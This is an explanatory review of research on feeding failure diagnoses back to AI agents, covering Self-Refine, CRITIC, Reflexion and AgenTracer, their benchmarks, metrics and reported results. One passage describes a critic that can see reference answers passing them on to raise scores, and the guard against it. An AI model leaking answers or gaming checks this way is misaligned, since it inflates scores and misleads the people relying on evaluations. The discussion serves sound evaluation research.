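# Does feeding failure diagnoses back to AI agents improve them? Self-Refine, CRITIC and repeated rounds of critique

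## What does it mean to feed a failure diagnosis back to an AI agent?

Failure-diagnosis feedback is text about what went wrong in an AI agent's failed attempt at a task, which the agent reads before or during another attempt. A language model usually writes it, sometimes the same model that made the attempt. The feedback changes only the text the model works from, so the model doesn't need retraining. Two methods, Self-Refine (2023) and CRITIC (2024), made the idea popular for single answers, such as a short program or a reply to a question. The idea is harder to apply to agents because one attempt may take dozens of steps, and the mistake may happen long before anything visibly goes wrong.

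A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, that it keeps no lasting memory and cannot act on the outside world. An agent is a model inside a program that provides memory and the ability to act. The program shows the model an observation, the model reasons about it and picks an action, such as searching the web or running code, and the result becomes the next observation. An agent system is one or more models working through a task this way. In a team, one model may browse the web while another writes code and a third assigns the work.

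The trajectory of an attempt is the full record of its messages, actions and observations, in order. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write it as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), where system states and actions alternate until the attempt stops. Only one agent acts at each step, and it may see only part of what came before. A testing agent, for example, may receive the latest code but not the discussion behind it. This partial view is one reason errors spread between agents. Qi and colleagues describe how an invented fact, a misdirected message or a wrong tool call can pass through several exchanges between agents, which obscures where it began.

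The outcome signal, which is separate from the diagnosis, is information about whether the attempt succeeded. It usually comes from an outside check, such as a hidden test or a reference answer.

One round of feedback consists of an attempt, a critique and a new attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential version for agents, with three parts. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the trajectory, and a self-reflection model reads both and writes a short note on what to do differently. The note goes into a memory, the environment resets, and the actor tries again with access to the note. In a typical failure on the paper's household tasks, the agent acted for many steps as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. The note could record the missed pick-up, which the actor had failed to find by retracing its own steps.

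### Four choices that define the loop

Two loops that share this outline can still differ in almost everything that affects the result: who writes the critique, what its writer can see, where the critique goes, and whether the new attempt starts from the beginning.

The simplest critic to set up is the agent's own model. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls the weakness of this approach circularity: when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, the same model cannot find the gap through self-reflection. Tools avoid part of the problem because a test result or an error message is accurate in itself, although the model may still misjudge what caused it. A critic can also be a second model with special training. Zhang and colleagues built AgenTracer-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, solely to identify the agent and the step responsible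 for a failure. Its written reasoning then serves as the critique.

An ordinary program can sometimes produce the diagnosis without a model. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) describes an agent in a text game that planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. A program rejected the plan and returned the position of the bad command, the command itself and the 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point. Feedback like this is hard to improve on, but it is only possible when a program can check the task's rules.

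A critic can find only the problems that are evident from what it sees. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested two feedback methods that critique only the failed final output. A wrong final answer shows that something went wrong but gives little idea where. The full trajectory contains far more evidence, but it is long and repetitive, which makes the evidence harder to find. Some designs also let the critic investigate. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic is itself an agent that works in a copy of the environment. It is instructed to check the work so far against the live state of the application without changing anything.

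The outcome signal needs more care than the rest, because a critic that can see the reference answer may pass it on to the agent and raise the score that way. For one set of tasks, *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) guards against this by instructing the critic that it may use the task description and the agent's trajectory but must not guess at the hidden tests or try to reconstruct them. Even so, sending the critic only failed attempts gives it the outside information that each attempt contains an error.

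The finished text can go to several places. Zhang and colleagues put it into the agent system for the next round of problem solving. Shinn and colleagues kept it in a memory that in practice held one to three notes, so that the prompt would stay within the model's limit. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) separates memory of a failed attempt at the same task from memory that carries over to other tasks, and the two need different tests. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) includes a test of the first kind, which freezes the stored lessons, switches off further reflection and gives each failed task one more attempt. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, the agent instead receives the text at a particular step during a run, along with a corrected action to carry out at once.

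The remaining choice is where the new attempt starts. A full restart discards even the correct steps, and the agent makes every early decision again. Luan and colleagues built an alternative called selective replay. Their system restarts the agents but, until it reaches a chosen step, checks that each model or tool call matches the record and returns the recorded result. At that step, it applies the correction and lets the agents continue live. Because the earlier history stays fixed, any change in the outcome must come from that step onward. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether their rounds begin with a clean environment, which makes their results somewhat harder to compare with others.

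*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) describes a small robotics trial designed to separate the effect of a critique from the effect of knowing that an attempt failed, which many larger experiments do not do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot that had to water a plant, and ran out of time. It then made two new attempts from the same initial state with the same random seed. Both times, it received the task instruction, a notice that the previous attempt had failed and three of the intentions behind its earlier actions. In one attempt it also received the critic's assessment of those three actions, including the remark that the nozzle still faced away from the plant, and it succeeded. In the other, the robot pulled the trigger with the bottle pointing the wrong way. With only one run of each kind, the difference could be due to luck.

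### One failed run and three diagnoses

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent team that had to find the region with the highest infant-formula sales in a company's data for the first quarter of 2024. The team answered "North", which was wrong. Three models then read the same trajectory to diagnose the failure.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, placed the failure at step 6, where the coding agent had hit an execution error. An agent system that acted on this diagnosis would repair the code and run it again. Even if the new code were flawless, it would still add up the figures in the same wrong file.

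Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model from Anthropic, also flagged the error at step 6 but included the possibility of deeper causes. This diagnosis is closer to the truth but not much easier to use. The team would have reason to look further back, but no indication of which step to check or what to look for. It might recheck the file, or rewrite the plan and fetch the same file again.

AgenTracer-8B traced the failure to step 2, where the web-browsing agent had retrieved a file with the wrong date, although the evidence became visible only at step 11. Researchers call step 2 the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This diagnosis makes it clear that the agent should next fetch the file for the first quarter of 2024, confirm the date, and redo the analysis from there.

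Zhang and colleagues report no reruns of this task under the three diagnoses, so these next actions are inferred from the diagnoses rather than observed. The team might also succeed without any diagnosis. A team that started over might happen to fetch the right file, and a team that learned only that "North" was wrong could rule out that region and guess among the others. Either could reach the correct answer and get the same final score as a team that had used a good critique.

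The tendency to blame the visible error also appears outside this run. *AgentTrace* (2026), which presents a different system with a similar name, gives an example in which a coding agent makes a mistake at step 3, a reviewing agent approves the code at step 4 and the program crashes at step 5. When asked for the root cause, a language model chose step 5.

### The test suites

Most of the evidence comes from a few public test suites, which differ in the agent's tasks and in the outside check used to measure success.

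- GAIA poses questions for a general assistant. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, list its demands as reasoning, use of the web and other tools, and understanding of material beyond text.
- Terminal-Bench sets jobs in a computer's command-line terminal, and hidden tests check the result.
- WebArena has agents find information, reach pages or change data on realistic websites. Luan and colleagues drew on WebArena-Verified Hard, a selection of 258 such tasks.
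- SWE-bench asks an agent to resolve real issues in existing software repositories, with the project's tests as the check.
- tau2-bench is the successor to tau-bench, which Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes as structured workflows for retail and service tasks, carried out through calls to other software.
- ALFWorld simulates a household in text. Shinn and colleagues used 134 of its environments, with tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer or chilling a tomato in the fridge.

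### Three measures of improvement

Results on these suites can look contradictory when researchers measure different things. The success rate after round k is the share of all tasks that the agent's attempts in that round solve. It can rise or fall, because the agent may solve new tasks but fail ones it solved before.

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k attempts. Luan and colleagues define it as pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ max(yᵢ₁, …, yᵢₖ), where N is the number of tasks and yᵢₐ is 1 if attempt a at task i passed and 0 otherwise. Another attempt can only raise each maximum or leave it unchanged, so pass@k cannot fall as k grows, however bad the feedback is.

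Suppose an agent solves five of ten tasks at first. After one round of critique, it attempts all ten again and solves four of the original five and one new task. After a second round, it solves three tasks it had solved before and one it had never solved.

| | First attempt | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in the latest attempt | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Solved at least once | 5 | 6 | 7 |

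The same invented agent got worse by one measure and better by the other. Which measure matters depends on how people use the system. If a reliable test can pick out the successful attempt, the second row fairly describes what the user gets. Without such a test, the user receives the latest answer and has no way to know that an earlier one was right.

Reflexion's best-known result is a cumulative total. Shinn and colleagues report that their agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 consecutive trials. Their comparison agent, which retried without writing reflections, also improved for about the first six trials before levelling off, so repetition alone would produce some of the rise in such a total.

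Diagnostic accuracy measures the critic's performance, not the agent's. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed trajectories in which the critic names the responsible agent. Step-level accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step annotated as decisive. On the infant-formula run, Qwen3-8B would score zero on both, because it named the code-writing agent at step 6 when the web-browsing agent had made the decisive error at step 2.

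A critic can predict failure accurately without improving the agent. Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic that predicted failure during a run, a simpler job than writing a diagnosis. When it predicted failure, their system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect separation of failing from succeeding runs. On a set of questions that require several lookups, one agent model, MiniMax-M2.1, dropped from 64 percent correct without the critic to 38.5 percent in the best of four versions of the scheme. Another model, GLM-4.7, scored 70.3 percent both without the critic and in its best version.

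## How do Self-Refine and CRITIC work, and what did they improve at first?

Self-Refine and CRITIC revise a single answer, which a model can read in full and rewrite. This is simpler than correcting an agent's run. Both methods date from 2023, and their original scores are out of date because they come from models such as GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and the first GPT-4. Newer models often check and revise their own reasoning before they answer, without being prompted to. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this built-in checking often rivals or beats methods that call a model several times. The early experiments are still useful because later agent systems borrowed their loops, and because several of them removed one part of the loop at a time to find out what it contributed.

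### Self-Refine: one model in three roles

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has one language model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it. Each step has its own prompt with a few worked examples. The examples in the generation prompt pair a task with an output. Those in the feedback prompt add a critique, and those in the refinement prompt add both a critique and an improved output.

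Let x be the task, M the model, yₜ the draft after t revisions and ‖ the joining of two pieces of text. The model first writes a draft:

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

It then criticises the current draft:

fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

Finally, it rewrites the draft with the critique in view:

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

The last prompt keeps the whole history of drafts and critiques, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

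The worked examples teach the model to write critiques that locate a problem and propose a change. In one task, the model had to turn a hostile review of a Las Vegas hotel into a positive one. Its draft called the hotel "worth considering" for people on a budget. The model then criticized that phrase as ambivalent, and its next version said the hotel might be "the perfect place for you".

The loop stops when the model finds nothing left to fix, when a score passes a threshold, or after a set number of revisions, usually four at most. If the critique includes scores, the method returns the highest-scoring draft, because a revision can improve one quality and damage another. For example, four successive acronyms for the same title scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The same model writes and scores the drafts, so this safeguard depends on the model's judgement.

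### Large gains in writing, almost none in arithmetic

Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks. The table gives the scores for six of them, before and after refinement.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 8.8 → 30.4 | 11.4 → 43.2 | 3.8 → 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 36.4 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 59.9 | 25.4 → 74.6 |
| Inventing an acronym | 41.6 → 56.4 | 27.2 → 37.2 | 30.4 → 56.0 |
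| Writing a sentence with 20–30 given concepts | 28.0 → 37.0 | 44.0 → 67.0 | 15.0 → 45.0 |
| Making a program faster | 14.8 → 23.0 | 23.9 → 27.5 | 27.3 → 36.0 |
| Solving grade-school maths problems | 64.1 → 64.1 | 74.8 → 75.0 | 92.9 → 93.1 |

Results on the seventh task, making code more readable, also improved with all three models. With GPT-4, every gain except the one in maths was statistically significant.

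The first three rows report preferences rather than accuracy. GPT-4 compared the original output with the refined one, and each figure is the share of comparisons that version won. When GPT-4 also wrote the reviews, the refined review won 36.2 percent of the time, the original won 3.8 percent, and the remaining 60 percent were ties. A model may favour its own writing, so human comparisons are a useful check. The researchers judged the reviews themselves, without knowing which method had produced which, and preferred the refined review in 75 percent of cases and the original in 21 percent.

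Madaan and colleagues also tested whether the critique helped beyond giving the model extra attempts. Human judges preferred the refined output to all four separate outputs that ChatGPT wrote without feedback. In another test, on slow programs, direct generation sped up 9.7 percent of them, two rounds of rewriting without a critique sped up 10.4 percent, and two rounds with a critique sped up 15.6 percent. The content of the critique also mattered. When it was replaced with a bare remark that something was wrong, rewritten reviews won 73 percent of comparisons on sentiment, down from 85 percent.

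These tasks suit self-critique because almost any draft has room to improve, and the critic can identify where, such as a required concept missing from a sentence or a lukewarm phrase in a review that should be glowing. Even an undiscerning critic can lead to improvements. For example, the sentiment prompt includes a worked example in which a review is described as being as negative as possible, followed by a request for an even more negative one.

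Errors are much harder to spot in a maths solution, since a wrong solution can read as smoothly as a right one. To find the error, the model may have to solve the problem it has just failed to solve. Although the feedback prompt stated that the code contained an error, 94 percent of ChatGPT's feedback on maths amounted to "everything looks good".

That figure covers right and wrong answers together, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT approved 94 percent of its mistakes. But ChatGPT answered 25.2 percent of the problems wrongly and objected to about 6 percent of its solutions. Even if every objection was to a wrong answer, it must have approved at least about 76 percent of its wrong answers.

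The models had trouble correcting errors as well as detecting them. In another test, the researchers used the reference answers to send only wrong solutions back for revision. Research papers call this an oracle setting because the system receives information it would not have in real use. GPT-3.5 rose from 64.1 to 68.9 percent and ChatGPT from 74.8 to 76.2 percent, while GPT-4 gained less than a point. ChatGPT corrected only about one in eighteen of its wrong answers.

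A manual review of 35 failed refinements, from maths and program-speed tasks, also found that most failures came from bad critiques. The critique suggested an unsuitable fix in 61 percent of cases and misidentified where the error was in 33 percent. The model mishandled a good critique in only 6 percent.

That last figure depends on a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model, often repeated its draft or invented a conversation even when given correct feedback. When ChatGPT did the critique and rewriting instead, the maths score rose from 24.2 to 40.5 percent. Because ChatGPT also wrote the new solutions, the gain cannot be attributed to the critique alone.

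### CRITIC: consulting a tool before judging the draft

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the cycle of draft, critique and revision but gives the critic a source of outside information. Its algorithm works as follows.

1. The model writes a first draft, ŷ₀, from the task and a prompt with worked examples.
2. It uses a tool to examine the current draft, ŷᵢ, and writes a critique, cᵢ, that includes the tool's reply.
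3. If the critique finds the draft correct, the system returns that draft.
4. Otherwise, the model writes ŷᵢ₊₁ from the task, the draft and the critique, and goes back to step 2 until it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

CRITIC defines the critique as cᵢ ~ P_M(· | ℘ ⊕ x ⊕ ŷᵢ, T), where ~ means the model samples the text, ℘ is the prompt, ⊕ joins text and T is the set of tools. The main difference from Self-Refine is T, because tools can supply information that neither the draft nor the model's memory contains.

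CRITIC's tool depends on the task. For factual questions, the model could send Google up to seven queries, and each returned at most 400 characters from the top page. For maths, the model wrote its solution as a Python program, and an interpreter returned either the error message or the final value. For offensive text, the tool was Perspective, a Google classifier that scores toxicity. The system inserted Perspective's highest score into a stock sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult".

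In practice, the stopping rules differed slightly from step 3. On questions and maths, the system stopped when the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row. On offensive text, it stopped when the toxicity score fell below 10 percent. It allowed up to three rounds for questions and four for the other tasks.

### How much the tools added

The table shows ChatGPT's results. The first three rows are sets of factual questions, scored by word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The others are sets of arithmetic problems, scored by the percentage solved. In the column without a tool, the model wrote its critique unaided.

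| Test set | First draft | Critique without tool | Critique with tool | With tool, only wrong answers revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| GSM8k | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial, and the results on factual questions support this. The full method gained 7.7 points on average, against 2.3 without the search engine. In arithmetic, however, the full method gained 7.0 points on average, and ChatGPT still gained 5.5 without the interpreter. An interpreter's output shows whether a program ran and what it printed, but not whether the program answers the question.

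Results with text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model of the time, were more mixed. Its GSM8k score rose from 70.1 to 72.2 percent with the interpreter and fell to 68.3 percent without it. Its SVAMP score fell from 84.0 to 80.7 percent either way. Gou and colleagues also cite a much worse result for Self-Refine on Codex, an OpenAI model for programming. Unaided revision cut its GSM8k score from 71.3 to 26.7 percent, while revising only the wrong answers raised it to 76.2 percent. Scores can drop sharply when a critic objects to correct answers, whereas approving nearly everything leaves them about the same.

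The toxicity result looks like the strongest case for tools. The researchers sampled 25 continuations of each opening text and counted how often at least one exceeded 50 percent toxicity. With ChatGPT, this happened for 19.2 percent of openings at first, 4.0 percent after revision with Perspective's scores, and 22.3 percent when the model scored toxicity itself. But Perspective also graded the final results, so the model was revising text against the same scores used to judge its success. The experiment shows that a model can follow a reliable score, but it is weaker evidence that another judge would find the text equally improved.

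On GSM8k, ChatGPT's first answers were wrong on 363 of 1,319 problems. CRITIC corrected 117 of these and changed 41 of the 956 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 76 problems, or nearly six percentage points. Later work on agents tracks the same two quantities as the repair rate, the share of failures that become successes, and the retention rate, the share of successes that remain successes. Here the repair rate was 32.2 percent and the retention rate was 95.7 percent.

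CRITIC repaired 57 percent of the obviously implausible answers, such as a negative value for a quantity that can't be negative, but only 27 percent of those with flawed reasoning. There were 281 cases of flawed reasoning and 61 of implausible answers.

The table's last column is another oracle setting, which doubled the gain on GSM8k from 5.7 to 11.4 points. Protecting the 41 right answers accounts for about three of the extra points. The rest presumably came from wrong answers that the ordinary critic would have accepted. A user who already had the reference answers would not need the system, so this column measures how well the model can repair known failures rather than what a user would get.

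Gou and colleagues also used the oracle setting to compare revision based on critiques with fresh attempts. For the fresh attempts, the model answered each factual question several times from scratch, and the researchers kept the answer with the best score. Revision gave more exactly correct answers, by an average of 4.5 percentage points for text-davinci-003 and 3.3 for ChatGPT. However, the fresh attempts had no search engine, so some of that lead may have come from the information the search found. With the open model LLaMA-2-13B, fresh attempts did better, getting 75.0 percent of the TriviaQA questions exactly right, against 59.5 percent for revision.

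### One arithmetic problem, with and without a tool

An avocado tree bears 50 fruits in its fifth year, three times as many in its sixth and seven times as many in its seventh. It bears none in its ninth year and 20 times the initial amount in its tenth. In its eighth year, it bears 200 fewer than in its tenth. How many does it bear in all?

In a run that Gou and colleagues published, the model's program tried to calculate the eighth year's figure by subtracting 200 from the tenth year's, which it had not yet calculated. Every formula was right, but the program could not run because its lines were in the wrong order.

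Self-Refine would give the program back to the model and ask it to check each block of code against the question. A careful critic might notice the order. But it could also confirm that 3 × 50, 7 × 50 and "tenth year minus 200" all match the question, and approve a program that produces no answer. (This half of the comparison is a reconstruction from Self-Refine's maths prompt.)

CRITIC ran the program first, and the interpreter returned an error saying that the variable for the tenth year was undefined. In its critique, the model explained that the program used the variable before defining it. The revision moved the definition up, and the new program printed the correct total, 2,350. The error message made the failure obvious and identified the variable at fault for the critic.

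A program that runs but gives the wrong answer is harder to catch. In another published run, 20 percent of a dance class took contemporary dance, 25 percent of the remaining students took jazz and the rest took hip-hop. The program subtracted 20 and 25 from 100 and printed 55 as the percentage for hip-hop. The right answer is 60, because the jazz students were a quarter of the remaining 80 percent, or 20 percent of the class. The critic found that 55 was between 0 and 100, went through the code and labeled it correct.

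The model then wrote a "better solution" anyway, which printed 60. According to the algorithm's third step, the loop should already have stopped. The final score counts the problem as solved, although the critique had found no error and the improvement came from writing the program again.

### Reflexion: taking a lesson into the next attempt

An agent often cannot fix a failed attempt by editing its final answer and has to act again. Shinn and colleagues described Self-Refine as limited to tasks that a model completes in a single piece of text. In their method, Reflexion, the agent makes a new attempt instead of rewriting a draft, and it can read its stored lessons when it starts.

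The loop needs a signal of whether an attempt succeeded, which determines when to write a lesson and when to stop. On HotpotQA, a program compared each answer with the reference. ALFWorld, the simulated household, signals only that a task is complete, so the researchers added a rule of thumb for detecting failure. The agent had to reflect if it repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own.

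Whether Reflexion helped depended largely on the quality of those tests. It raised GPT-4's success rate from 80.1 to 91.0 percent on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, but lowered it from 80.1 to 77.1 percent on MBPP, a similar set. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4 percent were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3 percent on MBPP. When a faulty program passed, the loop ended and Reflexion submitted it.

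Shinn and colleagues measured the effects of tests and written lessons separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60 percent with neither. With lessons but no tests, it solved 52 percent, because it could not tell when a program was already right and kept editing. With tests but no lessons, it stayed at 60 percent, and with both it reached 68 percent. Each difference from 60 percent is only four problems, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that the tests and the lessons depend on each other.

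Results on HotpotQA give more direct evidence that the lessons themselves help. Agents that only tried again solved none of the questions they had failed at first. In a version that supplied the relevant passages, written reflection added eight points to what the agent gained from rereading its last attempt. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Reflexion brought no significant benefit, and the researchers stopped after four trials. The agent wrote unhelpful lessons there and kept failing to come up with sufficiently different searches.

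A lesson can also help for a reason other than its diagnosis. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug and the lamp on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its written lesson, the agent blamed the order of its search and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug and switched on the lamp. The search order had hardly mattered, since both objects were in the same place. Knowing where to go helped, and the location was still correct because the room had reset to the same layout.

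The basic design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a new plan whenever its evaluator gives a score of zero, and stores at most three plans at a time.

### What changes when the output is a long trajectory

Researchers later applied Self-Refine and CRITIC to multi-agent systems, where several conditions behind the original results no longer hold.

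The outputs in the original experiments were short. A ten-line maths program fits easily into a prompt along with every earlier version and critique, but a few complete agent trajectories can exceed a model's context window.

Each draft also had a single author, and the model that received the critique could change any part of the text. In a team of agents, the agent that reads the critique may not be the one that made the mistake. For example, a coding agent without web access can do little with advice to fetch a different file.

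Errors also differ in where they become visible. A critic can find a dull phrase or an undefined variable in the draft, but in the infant-formula run, the first visible evidence of the wrong file appeared nine steps after the error.

Finally, a discarded draft has no lasting effects, but an agent may already have deleted a file, sent a message or changed a customer's order before the critic reads its work. A better plan does not undo those actions, so the next attempt needs either a clean copy of the environment or a critique that accounts for the changes.

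## What happened when their critiques were fed to agent systems for three rounds?

In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave agent systems critiques from Self-Refine, CRITIC and their own diagnostic model, AgenTracer-8B, over three rounds. They report that CRITIC lowered the success rate while AgenTracer-8B raised it. Their description omits several details that affect how to interpret these changes.

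The experiment used three agent systems. MetaGPT is a hand-designed software team with roles such as architect and engineer. OWL Workforce is a general assistant team that led the open-source systems on GAIA in June 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. MaAS, introduced in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025), puts together a different team for each question. It uses a small network to choose among building blocks such as tool use, a debate between models or a majority vote over five answers.

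The tasks came from GAIA, HumanEval+ and MATH-500. *L-MTP* (2025) describes HumanEval+ as 164 Python problems with many more tests than the original HumanEval, and MATH-500 as 500 problems from the larger MATH collection.

When an agent system failed a task, the researchers gave one of three critics the trajectory but not the correct answer. GPT-4.1 wrote the critiques for both Self-Refine and CRITIC. AgenTracer-8B, which was trained with rewards for naming the agent and step responsible for a failure, supplied the reasoning behind its verdict as its critique. The researchers then gave the critique to the agent system for the next round.

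| Agent system and benchmark | Critic | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| MaAS on GAIA | CRITIC | −4.9% at round 2, −5.5% at round 3 |
| OWL Workforce on GAIA | AgenTracer-8B | +4.8% |
| MaAS on MATH-500 | AgenTracer-8B | +14.21% |

Zhang and colleagues give only these numbers in the text and show the rest in a chart. They add that CRITIC consistently lowered performance and that AgenTracer-8B improved it in every setting. They give no figure for Self-Refine but say that AgenTracer-8B did far better than Self-Refine on MaAS with MATH-500. The largest stated loss and the largest stated gain both involve MaAS, but on different benchmarks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better one critic was than the other.

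### How large the changes were

A fall of 4.9 percent usually means 4.9 percentage points, but the MATH-500 gain of 14.21 percent casts some doubt on that reading. If a system attempts 500 problems once each, its score can only change in steps of 0.2 points, so it can't rise by exactly 14.21 points. The figure could be an average over many runs or come from a different number of problems. It could also be a relative gain. For example, going from 380 solved problems to 434 is an increase of 14.21 percent, but it raises the score by only 10.8 points.

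The difference matters most for GAIA, where scores can be low. In its original paper, MaAS scored 20.69 percent on GAIA using the small model GPT-4o mini. From a similar starting point, a relative fall of 5.5 percent would be only about one percentage point.

Even if the figures are percentage points, they may represent few tasks. *SCOPE* (2025) notes that GAIA has 165 validation questions and 301 test questions, whose answers are not public. On the 165 validation questions, CRITIC's two drops would be about eight and nine questions, so the further decline between rounds 2 and 3 would be a single question. On the 372 questions used in the original MaAS paper, the two drops would be about 18 and 20 questions. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many questions they used or how many times they repeated the experiment.

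Agent scores also vary between runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six agent configurations on a version of SWE-bench. Scores could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) reports comparable variation on GAIA, where two versions of an agent had standard deviations of 3.5 and 1.9 points over eight runs.

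For the more variable of those agents, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points (3.5 × √2), so a drop as large as CRITIC's would be quite ordinary. For the steadier agent, such a drop would be less ordinary, at nearly twice the standard deviation. MaAS could well be closer to the more variable agent, because it selects its teams partly at random and its original experiments ran the models at a setting that leaves their output fairly random.

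Consistent falls in scores are better evidence of harm than the size of any one fall, since chance should raise some scores and lower others. But successive rounds on the same tasks are not independent tests, because an early critique that stays in the system could lower the score in every later round.

### Which tasks the systems attempted again

MaAS's reported drops in success rate appear to be relative to its starting point, which would mean that it later failed some tasks it had already solved. That could not have happened if the researchers had kept every success and retried only the failures. Zhang and colleagues describe feedback on failed trajectories but don't explain what happened to solved tasks between rounds.

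The systems may have attempted the solved tasks again without feedback, in which case some losses would be due to chance. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of coding agents on web projects, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two first attempts under the same conditions. But chance also turns failures into successes, so a system that repeats every task without feedback should score the same on average. Chance would therefore explain an unlucky result more easily than a consistent decline.

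It is also possible that CRITIC reviewed the successful attempts and found fault with some of them, as it did in its original arithmetic test, where it turned 41 right answers into wrong ones. Or the researchers may have added the critiques to the instructions for the whole agent system, so that advice about one question affected its work on others. Their description fits either procedure.

The same uncertainty affects AgenTracer-8B's gains. Zhang and colleagues do not mention a comparison group that tried again without feedback. If the systems retried only their failures, some of the gain would come from luck. If they repeated every task, as the drops in score with CRITIC suggest, luck alone should have left the average unchanged, so the gains would be more impressive. Even then, some of the improvement may come from the agents knowing that their previous answer was wrong.

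### Whether the critics competed on equal terms

Zhang and colleagues name the model behind CRITIC but don't mention any tools. If GPT-4.1 had only the trajectory, it was using CRITIC without tools, its main feature, and a fall would not be surprising. When Gou and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on the AmbigNQ questions, it got 44.2 percent exactly right at first, 50.0 percent after critiques with a search engine and 42.0 percent after critiques without one.

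AgenTracer-8B had an advantage of its own, because its training data overlapped with the test. The data included trajectories from MetaGPT and OWL Workforce, and tasks from GAIA and MATH, which contains MATH-500. Only MaAS and HumanEval+ were new to it. Zhang and colleagues chose this mixture to test the model on both familiar and unfamiliar systems and tasks.

AgenTracer-8B's 4.8 percent gain came with OWL Workforce on GAIA, a pairing that appears in its training data. The model may have learned how that system tends to fail, or may have seen some of the same questions. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many questions overlapped. The gain with MaAS on MATH-500 is somewhat better evidence that the model can help an unfamiliar system, because it had not trained on MaAS. The fairest test would be MaAS on HumanEval+, where both the system and the tasks were new, but Zhang and colleagues give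 no figure for it.

### Explanations for the difference

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the diagnosis. They argue that AgenTracer-8B gives the agents reliable corrections, while ordinary reflection gives them no useful insight into complex trajectories. Errors in such trajectories can stay hidden, as in the infant-formula run.

*LEAF* (2026) supports part of this explanation with an experiment on eight robot tasks, which varied the feedback given after the same set of failures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 recovered in 43.3 percent of cases when told only that the previous attempt had failed, and in 93.3 percent when also told the true physical cause. GPT-6 Astra improved from 28.6 to 71.4 percent. A correct diagnosis can therefore help much more than knowing only that an attempt failed, at least when the researchers supply the diagnosis. The experiment did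 not test whether a wrong diagnosis does harm.

AgenTracer-8B usually misidentified the decisive step in a separate test without the correct answers, which complicates the explanation. It named the exact step in 21 percent of failures from one collection and 37 percent from another, compared with 3 and 22 percent for GPT-4.1. Its reasoning might help even when its verdict is wrong, for example by mentioning the real problem. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the agents improved more after correct diagnoses than after incorrect ones, which would test their explanation directly.

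*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites work by Yang, who found that agents make more errors on a retry when the failed attempt is still in the text they read. On software tasks, a forecast that ignored this effect overestimated success within three attempts by 17.4 points. CRITIC's feedback could also have caused such errors if it repeated much of the failed attempt. However, AgenTracer-8B's reasoning presumably discussed the failed steps too, so this would explain the difference only if CRITIC repeated more of them.

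MaAS selects a team for each question, so the next team may not include the agent that a critique is meant for. MaAS also uses Self-Refine, with up to five revisions, as one of its building blocks, so a critique from outside could reach a team that already criticises and rewrites its own answers.

### Tests with newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DENSE*, reproduced the fall with one newer model and found gains with three others. Each agent attempted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, or 81 for a model that could not read images. It attempted every task three times, and after each attempt it made a new one with feedback. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they state clearly that the agents repeated solved tasks as well as failed ones. The environment was reset each time, and the agents did not learn whether they had succeeded unless the feedback included test results.

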